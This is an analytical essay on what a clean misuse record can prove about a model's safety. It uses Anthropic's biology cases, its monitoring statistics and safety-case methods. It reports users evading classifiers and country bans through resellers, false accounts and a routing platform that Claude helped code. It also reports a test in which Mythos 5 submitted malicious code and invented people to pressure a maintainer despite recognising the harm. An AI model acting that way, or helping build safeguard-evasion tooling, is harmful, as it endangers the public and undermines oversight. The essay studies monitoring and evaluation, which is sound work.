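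No other large developer appears to have published comparable cases since. OpenAI released a new threat report on 8 October, but CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes only Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. Given what the Journal reported in July, the lack of published cases does not show that nobody brings biological projects to ChatGPT.

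### The five cases

All five cases involved working scientists and some effort to get around Anthropic's controls, which bar users in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The table compares the cases on points relevant to whether an absence of observed misuse is evidence that a model is safe, and omits the scientific details.

| Subject of the research | How the case came to light | What the classifier did | Model | How the user hid | Claude's contribution, according to Anthropic | Access after the ban |
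|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Classifier blocked a grant application in May 2026 | Blocked all the requests about the application | Not stated | A platform using American servers, resellers and false accounts | None on the blocked requests; later, editing of research documents | Regained within days |
| Bird flu | Found in May 2026, method not stated | Confined the work to the weakest models | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | An American server and an anonymous email address | Limited and mostly clerical | Not stated |
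| The virus family that includes smallpox | Not stated | Did not block the work | Opus 5 | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Not stated |
| Venoms | Not stated; account banned in May 2026 | Let most of the work through | Not stated | Evaded the country restrictions | No estimate | Not stated |
| Toxins | Not stated; account banned in May 2026 | Let most of the work through | Not stated | Evaded the country restrictions and kept progress reports vague | No estimate | Not stated |

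In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange about an application that proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. A military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic's staff still investigated the blocked exchanges, and so discovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists. A company that counted the block as a success and did not investigate further would have missed the platform.

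The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says its classifiers forced this person to use weaker models, which is plausible because the classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. But Anthropic doesn't describe the researcher trying a stronger model and failing, and another user might choose a weaker model because it is cheaper. The protection also depended on the inability argument, which Anthropic still uses for its weaker models. Anthropic's low estimate of the uplift in this case depends partly on the same argument.

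That estimate is the only explicit one in the five cases, and it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Nobody knows how far any of these scientists would have got without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves labour, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 brought anyone closer to a weapon. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no case in Anthropic's account that scientists couldn't have managed without AI, although he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes him in a survey of the reactions.

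The cases are much better evidence that scientists want to use Claude for sensitive research than that Claude gives them a dangerous ability. They help show that people try, which is half of premise 4, but they provide little evidence about whether people would succeed with a more capable model.

### Why the classifier let some of the work through

The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known biological weapons capable of a catastrophe. These two researchers were experts designing new compounds of a kind that can become medicines or poisons. The venom project explicitly aimed to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the same molecules could have been a starting point for something that paralyses people.

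A classifier strict enough to stop such a project would also stop a drug company doing the same work. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits and prevent the harm without a reliable way to tell what the user wants. The smallpox-family application got through for a similar reason. It proposed to study how to make a virus weaker, which could be just as useful to someone trying to keep a virus dangerous.

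A report from Anthropic that its classifier had flagged no dangerous work on toxins could have been true while both projects continued. The classifier was working as intended, but the absence of flags would have been almost no evidence of whether this kind of work was happening.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. If the same scientists had lived in a country where Claude is available, Anthropic would not have had this reason to ban them, and the projects might never have become cases. The record therefore depends partly on where users live. It could also depend on how a company classifies its bans, since a company that counted only bans for biological misuse could have left out both cases.

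### The platform that sent requests to other models

At first, the platform behind the chikungunya application sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the May bans, its developer changed the system to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, the developer tested it with prompts that Claude normally refuses. The test failed if any of them reached Claude.

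This second design is worse for anyone relying on Anthropic's records. When a user asks Claude first and then goes elsewhere, Anthropic at least has a refusal to investigate, as it did in May. If the platform recognises the sensitive request in advance and sends it to another model, Anthropic receives nothing. If customers made 100 such requests a month, Anthropic could see 100 refusals from a platform that tries Claude first, but none from one that always avoids Claude. The misuse would appear to have stopped, even though customers may be getting as much help as before, or more.

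Claude wrote much of the code for this change. The developer had described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals, which many honest biologists also complain about. A monitor checking only for dangerous biology would probably not have flagged the programming.

It isn't clear how much the refusals slowed the research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't name the other model or say whether it answered. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents from the project. The documents described the changes to the virus in terms of lost functions rather than gained ones. Anthropic infers from them that the scientists had gone beyond writing a proposal.

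The bans didn't keep the platform off Claude either. Its operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing it further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists who used the platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. To its credit, Anthropic noticed the return, and it says it is banning the accounts it detects. A count of banned accounts would still overstate how many users had lost access, and one determined operator could raise it repeatedly by opening new accounts.

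### A 30-day search

Besides the five cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harm. Because these were a minority, there were at most about 17, but Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't give the number or identify the projects.

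This search is better evidence than the five selected cases in one respect, because it covers a stated period and includes the unremarkable projects. It suggests that most biology done on Claude by scientists at such institutions is not alarming, though the five cases alone might give the opposite impression. The search doesn't cover the general public, so it doesn't show how many people without an institution ask Claude about weapons. It also includes only activity that Anthropic could connect to an institution, so it would miss scientists who hid their affiliation well.

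Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", without mentioning that most were ordinary. The mistake was easy to make because the sentence just before the figure in Anthropic's text is about potentially concerning activity on its platform.

Multiplying the figure by 12 wouldn't give a yearly total, because it would count a project that lasts several months more than once. Suppose projects start at a steady rate and each lasts six months. A search of one month would then find every project that started in that month or the six before it, so finding 35 would mean about five new projects a month, or 60 a year. If each project lasted one month, finding 35 would mean about 210 new projects a year. Anthropic hasn't published how long the projects lasted.

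### Disagreement over what the cases mean

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the five cases intended harm, and it withheld their names partly because of the risk to them and their laboratories. It describes the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", a passage that Bettelheim and Owens (2026) also quote in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. It concludes that researchers linked to hostile states are doing significant work with possible military uses and routinely evade its restrictions. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said of the chikungunya project in an interview with Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

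Anthropic also chose the five cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such cases are. There might be hundreds of less notable ones, or hardly any.

Outsiders can't check the cases. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous X user who complained that Anthropic had again made claims "that cannot be verified", and mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to advertise their models' power. An anonymous post carries little authority, but the complaint about verification is fair, because outsiders would need names to assess the research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that to judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence that the country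 had such a programme.

Two specialists who read the report before publication went further than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens. Anthropic didn't name the countries in these cases or connect any of the scientists to a biological weapons programme, though Weber may well be right that Russia, China and North Korea have such programmes. If Weber and Monarez saw only what Anthropic published, that material doesn't justify their conclusions.

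Koblentz thought treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme would be a leap. He said that all the pathogens involved already circulate somewhere and threaten public health, and that the American military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Scientists often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, and may use a harmless stand-in for the virus.

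Wain-Hobson, himself a virologist, replies that all five users tried to hide their identity and get round the safeguards, which he doesn't think conscientious researchers would do. His point is weakened by the fact that even an honest scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude at all. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the users could have been legitimate researchers who just wanted the help available to their American and European colleagues.

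Suppose that one in 100 scientists doing this kind of research in blocked countries works for a weapons programme. All 100 would have to hide their location, so learning that a scientist did so leaves the probability that they work for such a programme at 1%. The toxin researcher's request to keep progress reports vague is more informative, because many honest scientists wouldn't make it. If scientists in weapons programmes were three times as likely as the others to make that request (a likelihood ratio of 3), the probability would rise to about 3%. That would justify an investigation, but it is far from proof, and a scientist might also be vague to keep unpublished work from rivals.

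Work on a more transmissible virus is still dangerous even if everyone involved wants a vaccine, because a laboratory accident can cause an epidemic and someone else can later misuse the results. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whom Wain-Hobson quotes, agrees that the cases are not evidence of an imminent attack, but he is still very worried about AI accelerating advanced biology while public trust in health institutions declines.

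### Counting misuse when intent is unclear

If misuse requires intent to cause or prepare harm, Anthropic's disclosure contains no confirmed case of biological misuse. If potential misuse counts, there are at least five cases, plus an unknown number from the 30-day search. Counting every project linked to a hostile state's institutions would give about 35 cases from that search alone.

A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore truthfully say that it has never observed anyone preparing a biological weapon with its model, and a critic could truthfully reply that it has observed potential misuse for biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell from either statement how many weapons projects there were. Suppose that a service hosts 1,000 projects of this kind, two of them for a weapons programme, and that their transcripts all look alike. A reviewer would count no weapons projects if they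 required proof of intent and 1,000 if they counted everything suspicious, and reading the transcripts more carefully wouldn't make either count more accurate.

Even asking the scientists might not reveal a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. Scientists in a similar programme today could use Claude and honestly deny any intention to cause harm.

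The ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's report asked openly about poisons and weapons, but it isn't known whether any of them had a laboratory or a plan. The scientists using Claude worked at credible institutions on serious projects, but nothing they wrote established that they wanted a weapon. A definition of misuse based on explicit requests would count many harmless people and miss a competent state programme.

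This affects the argument from a clean record under either definition of misuse. If misuse requires proven intent, the chance of detection, *d*, is close to zero for sophisticated users, since they have no reason to reveal what they want. Seeing no misuse from them is very weak evidence that there was none. If misuse includes any research that could serve a weapon, detection is easier, but the number of cases would be about the same whether or not the model could help build a weapon, because biologists would use it for ordinary work either way.

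Investigators would need to know who pays for the research and what the institution does with the results to tell the two kinds of project apart. A provider can sometimes learn this from what users upload, as Anthropic did when it discovered the military institute. Governments may have other sources, and Anthropic gave them its findings on that case. Unless governments publish what they learn, the public can't tell whether the chikungunya project was misuse or a false alarm.

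## What a clean record can support, and how to make it stronger

A clean record supports a developer's next step only if premise 6 holds and conditions stay as they were. The record covers one model with one set of safeguards, used by particular people over a particular period. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a recall of 20%, so its clean record is compatible with 15 unseen cases of misuse. If the developer then opens the model to five times as many people who want to misuse it, the same rate of misuse per person would produce up to 75 cases in the next period, even if the model hasn't changed.

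### "Proven in use"

Engineers have written rules for deciding when past service counts as evidence. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. The builder of such a system normally needs evidence that each component's makers used methods that avoid dangerous design faults. Under the standard, the builder can instead use a component that is "proven in use", meaning its service history gives enough reason to trust it.

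Such a component needs a narrow, clearly specified function. The builder must document that past conditions of use were the same as the new ones or close enough, and must analyse the effect of any difference. The builder must also know how long the component has operated, and may count only the time when people effectively detected and reported all its failures.

A pressure sensor can meet these conditions, but a language model fails the first because people can ask it for almost anything. It also rarely stays the same for long. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that a company building on someone else's model may not control when that model changes, so it may be unable to keep using the version that passed the safety checks. They add that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, sometimes only once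 people are using it. A new model therefore has no full specification to check against the old one's, as a builder could do when replacing a sensor.

Anthropic changed Fable 5 within days of its launch. On 10 June, after users complained, it withdrew hidden restrictions on some requests about language-model research, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5.1 added a new protection against copying. By late November there was a Fable 5.2, and Anthropic had limited its ability to do AI research, as Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports. A builder following IEC 61508 would have to analyse each of these changes before applying the old version's record to the new one.

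Conditions of use can change even when the model doesn't. Connecting a model to a program that runs its commands gives attackers many more opportunities than they have when it only answers questions. Launching in a new country or cutting the price also brings in users whom the record doesn't cover. Developers know how many prompts they receive, but only prompts from people attempting misuse count as exposure, and developers can't identify all of those. The requirement to detect failures is the hardest to meet, because most reasons to doubt premise 2 are reasons to think that some misuse goes unseen.

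A well-run service may update its classifiers every day, and on a strict reading of the rules, each update would restart its service history. Leaving the model and safeguards unchanged to preserve the record would be a bad idea, because known jailbreaks would go unfixed. Assessments should therefore cover the developer's whole way of running the service, including how quickly it finds and fixes weaknesses.

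### Nine weeks of Fable

Anthropic's statement about its strongest models is a good test of what a clean record can support. On 10 September 2026, the company wrote that only one misuse case in its threat report, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period of about 39 weeks.

Fable was available for less than a quarter of that time. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, then had to suspend it for about 18 days because the American government imposed export controls. The government had lifted them by 30 June, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. That leaves about nine weeks of use to the end of August. Many of the cases in the report came too early to have involved Fable. For instance, Anthropic had found four of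 the five biological cases by the end of May.

The Mythos models have been available for longer, but to far fewer people. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April for selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and later restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Anthropic reports that it has seen no attempts to distil either model, and notes that the general public can't access them. The restricted access is probably enough to explain why it has seen no attempts. A handful of contractors did get into Mythos Preview without permission, but only for about two weeks.

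The report covers only notable cases, so the phrase "none of the misuse cases" leaves open whether routine misuse of Fable was found and left out. On hacking, the report makes the broader claim that no malicious activity was found on Fable or Mythos.

Fable's safeguards may also affect which model misuse is attributed to. The system passes some biology requests to Opus 5, and Infobae reports that Anthropic had also planned to send some hacking and chemistry questions to a weaker model. If someone asks Fable for dangerous help and Opus answers, the case may be recorded as misuse of Opus.

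Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a poorly protected Fable would have led to five detectable cases of misuse in nine weeks, and that Anthropic takes three months on average to find one. Only about a third of the cases, or 1.7 on average, would have been found by 10 September, and the chance of finding none would be 19%. An observer who started with a 50% probability that Fable was poorly protected would end at 16%. If Anthropic would have considered only one of the five cases notable enough to publish, the chance of seeing none would be 72%, and the observer would end at 42%. Anthropic's claim is therefore stronger evidence about hacking, where its wording is broader, than about other kinds of misuse.

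The claim best supports the most modest of the three conclusions that people draw from clean records, which is that misuse of these models had done little harm so far. It gives some support to the conclusion that Fable's safeguards work, mainly because Zhipu's staff tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. However, attackers who wanted a chatbot for fraud may have preferred a cheaper model.

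The claim doesn't support the conclusion that the models lack dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion. The company writes that tests clearly showed its 2025 models weren't capable enough to help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer rule this out for its current models. It therefore put stronger safeguards on Fable.

Later disclosures haven't overturned the claim, though they could still be relevant to it. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) described a campaign in which hackers got into the administration pages of 429 websites and took records from four Ukrainian organisations. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reported that researchers found Claude Code among the tools of hackers who broke into servers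 in four countries, but that AI's exact role was unclear. Those hackers exploited flaws that became public on 21 October, so the attack probably came after the period Anthropic described. Claude Code can run on different Claude models, so its presence alone doesn't show that Fable took part in either attack.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published findings about a July hacking test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. This was an action by the model, not misuse, so Anthropic's claim still stands. But Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its general-release models, and the episode is a direct reason not to infer from the clean misuse record that the model is harmless without them.

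### Measuring what the monitoring misses

Developers can measure *d*, the chance of detection, by hiring testers to act out misuse on the live service without telling the reviewers, then counting how many of these planted cases lead to an investigation. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate of *d* is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. Even if they catch all 50, they could still be missing up to about 6% of such cases, which is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

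The tests should resemble real misuse. Some testers should use several accounts or API keys that appear stolen, and some should spread a project over months. The developer should publish recall separately for careless and careful testers, because a high average could hide recall near zero for the careful ones. The developer should count a flag as a success only if someone acts on it.

Planting requests regularly would also reveal when monitoring has stopped. If someone had planted one request a week and checked that it reached the log, they would probably have found the eleven-month fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a week or two.

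But testers can only plant the kinds of misuse they think of, and they can't complete a weapon. Another method, called capture–recapture, uses real cases. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch approximates the share of all the lake's fish that they caught the first time. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many patients are missing from disease registers.

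A developer could apply it with two detectors that work independently, such as its own classifiers and tips from victims and police. Suppose that in one month the classifiers find 40 cases and the tips lead to 30, of which ten are the same. The tips revealed ten of the 40 cases that the classifiers had found, so their recall seems to be about 25%. If 30 cases are 25% of the total, the total is

40 × 30 / 10 = 120.

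Together, the two detectors found 60 different cases (40 + 30 − 10), which leaves about 60 that neither found. The estimated total of about 120 is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples lowers it to about 115, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 160.

The method also goes wrong when some cases are easier to find than others. Suppose there are really 200 misusers, of whom 50 are careless and 150 careful, and that each detector finds 60% of the careless and 4% of the careful. Each will find about 36 people, with about 18 in common. The formula then estimates about 71 misusers, about a third of the true number, because both detectors keep finding the same careless people. Developers should therefore treat the result as a minimum unless they have good reason to think the detectors miss different people. If neither detector finds anything, the formula gives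 zero divided by zero, so it can't help directly with catastrophic misuse, but it can show how much monitoring misses for common kinds of misuse.

### Coverage figures, searches of old traffic and outside audits

A claim that nobody has observed misuse would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how much the developer had examined. Useful figures include what share of traffic the developer stores and for how long, how many customers it has exempted from classifiers, how many flags it received, and how many of those a person read. The developer should also publish the number of blocked attempts, which gives a minimum for how often people try to misuse the model.

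Developers can publish such figures. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's original restrictions on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026). The filters on hacking, biology and chemistry matter more for judging misuse. Infobae reports that Edwin Arbus, who handles community communications for Anthropic, gave no equivalent number for them when he defended the company's conduct in November.

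A developer that has kept its traffic can search it again whenever its detectors improve. If the first search finds 50% of the misuse and a later one finds 40% of what the first missed, total recall rises to 70%. If the second search also finds nothing, the clean record becomes stronger evidence of safety. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which its models broke into real systems during evaluations, and reported three. It later discovered a fourth, involving Opus 4.6, which led it to review 481 million transcripts. The first review missed at least one of four incidents, even though they occurred in Anthropic's own tests, where nobody was trying to deceive the monitors.

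A 30-day retention limit makes most such searches impossible, which is a drawback even when customers have good reasons to want the privacy.

All these figures come from a company with an interest in the answer, so somebody else should check them. An auditor would need to plant tests without warning, choose which flags to read, and see the cases that the company investigated but didn't publish. The findings on Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project give some idea of the benefit, because readers had both Anthropic's account and an outside one from AISI. AISI found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm real people and carried on. Anthropic separately replayed the test from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Misuse cases would be harder to audit because they contain customers' private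 data, but a government institute could probably do it under secrecy rules.

### A prediction made in advance

Before a release, a developer could write down how many visible cases of misuse it would expect from a dangerous model and how many from a safe one. Otherwise almost any result can seem reassuring. The developer can call the model safe if there are no cases, and can still say that ten is few for a service with millions of users.

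Suppose the developer predicts that people will use the model in a certain kind of fraud whatever happens, and that over six months its monitoring will find 12 cases if the model makes the fraud much easier and three if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for finding *k* cases is then

(12/3)^k × exp(−9).

| Cases found | Likelihood ratio, dangerous to safe | Probability of danger, starting from 50% |
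|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 7 | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 129 | 99% |

If a developer predicts that it will find three cases of misuse even from a safe model, then finding three is strong evidence that the model is safe in this respect. A count above zero can be more convincing than zero, because it confirms that the monitoring works. If the developer finds none, it should check the monitoring for a fault before treating the result as evidence of safety.

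An honest prediction of the amount of catastrophic misuse would be close to zero for both kinds of model. Recording that prediction before release would at least make clear that six months without any observed won't settle which kind was released, and the developer would find it awkward to claim otherwise afterward.

### Deployment data as a signal

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the British defence standard's definition, which limits the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Premise 6 is therefore part of the definition, and whoever makes the case has to keep it up to date.

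*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such a case for a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. Its imaginary developer can't use the inability argument, so it has to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through and how long it takes. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds hours to their recorded time, because a real ban would waste the tester's time. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get back in.

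The developer then converts delay into risk. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests that someone has had answered, *Q* the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the extra days they need to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Their chance of success is then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given number of days. In other words, the safeguards don't stop anyone from reaching a given point, but make them take longer to get there. The harm prevented depends on how many people give up. Suppose a project needs 300 answers at ten a day, and the safeguards add 60 days. If 60% of those who start would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 90 days, the safeguards cut the number who finish by five-sixths. Multiplying by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success gives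 the expected harm, and subtracting the harm expected without the model gives the model's contribution.

The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a fixed threshold. It keeps the red team or a bounty programme running while the model is in use, with a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate starts to rise towards the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month. That would have been soon enough in an example simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, because a novice's project is slow and the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

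This use of deployment data differs from the argument from a clean record because the continuing evidence comes mostly from people the developer pays to attack the model. The developer knows roughly how many hours they spend and will normally hear when they succeed, since they want their reward. If skilled testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, that is stronger evidence than 1,000 hours of ordinary use with no observed misuse.

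In the safety case, bad news triggers a response within a month, but the absence of reported misuse doesn't by itself permit anything. Someone who treats that absence as proof of safety would use it to justify taking more risk, by widening access or relaxing a safeguard. A developer could add real misuse cases to the signal under the same rule. Reacting to a false alarm means customers lose some access for a few weeks, whereas people may die if the developer wrongly trusts an absence of reports about weapons. The harm from false alarms isn't trivial, though, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

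Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who work for more than two weeks, whereas the scientists in the September 2026 biology cases were experts at institutions. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, which seems optimistic. If someone could do great harm with a few answers in a few days, a month would be far too slow, and they leave that problem open.

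Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little solid evidence that safety cases in general make industries safer. They also acknowledge that safety cases can turn into mere paperwork, as a review noted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. A developer could write an excellent misuse safety case and then fail to restrict access when the signal changes. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the developer has ever acted on such a change, and how fast.

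### Learning from gradual deployment

The best argument for paying attention to deployment is that some weaknesses appear only in use. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects new ways around safeguards to emerge after release, and more people to look for them. A developer who releases a model gradually can find and fix these weaknesses before more people get access. Anthropic used the AI-run hacking campaigns it found in 2025 to build detectors for such attacks, and no laboratory test would have given it the same examples. Gradual release also gives others time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.

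Anthropic appears to have followed this approach with Mythos. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned a wide release for February 2026 but delayed it by four months to build protections. In the meantime, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws.

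The main objection to gradual deployment is that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them and can undo them. A developer can learn about fraud by letting some happen, because each case is small and helps the developer understand the next. With a biological weapon, the first clear evidence of danger might be an epidemic. Until then, the developer would see no misuse, whether the model was safe or was dangerous but had not yet been used to cause harm. Gradual deployment could then make matters worse, because each stage without observed misuse would increase confidence and make the next stage easier to approve.

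Defenders of gradual deployment can reply that a catastrophe usually has precursors, such as jailbreaks, suspicious projects and failed attempts, and that the developer can respond to these. This is a good reply when the developer can see the precursors and respond before the harmful project succeeds. It is weaker when the first users are vetted companies, as with Mythos. Hardly any of them would try to build a weapon, so their record can reveal bugs and accidental harms but very little about what hostile members of the public would do. The reply mostly fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

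The size of each step in a staged release also matters. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 people and then to another 10,000, for three months each, and perfect monitoring finds no misuse. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 11,000, so if the next step adds 100,000 people, there could be up to 27 cases among them. If the developer had instead added 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people without incident and then added 8,000, the same calculation would allow for only three or four cases in the last group. Doubling keeps each new group about as large as all the earlier groups combined, but it is slower. Starting from 1,000 people, the developer would take 21 months to reach a step that adds at least 100,000, compared with six months if each group were ten times the size of the last.
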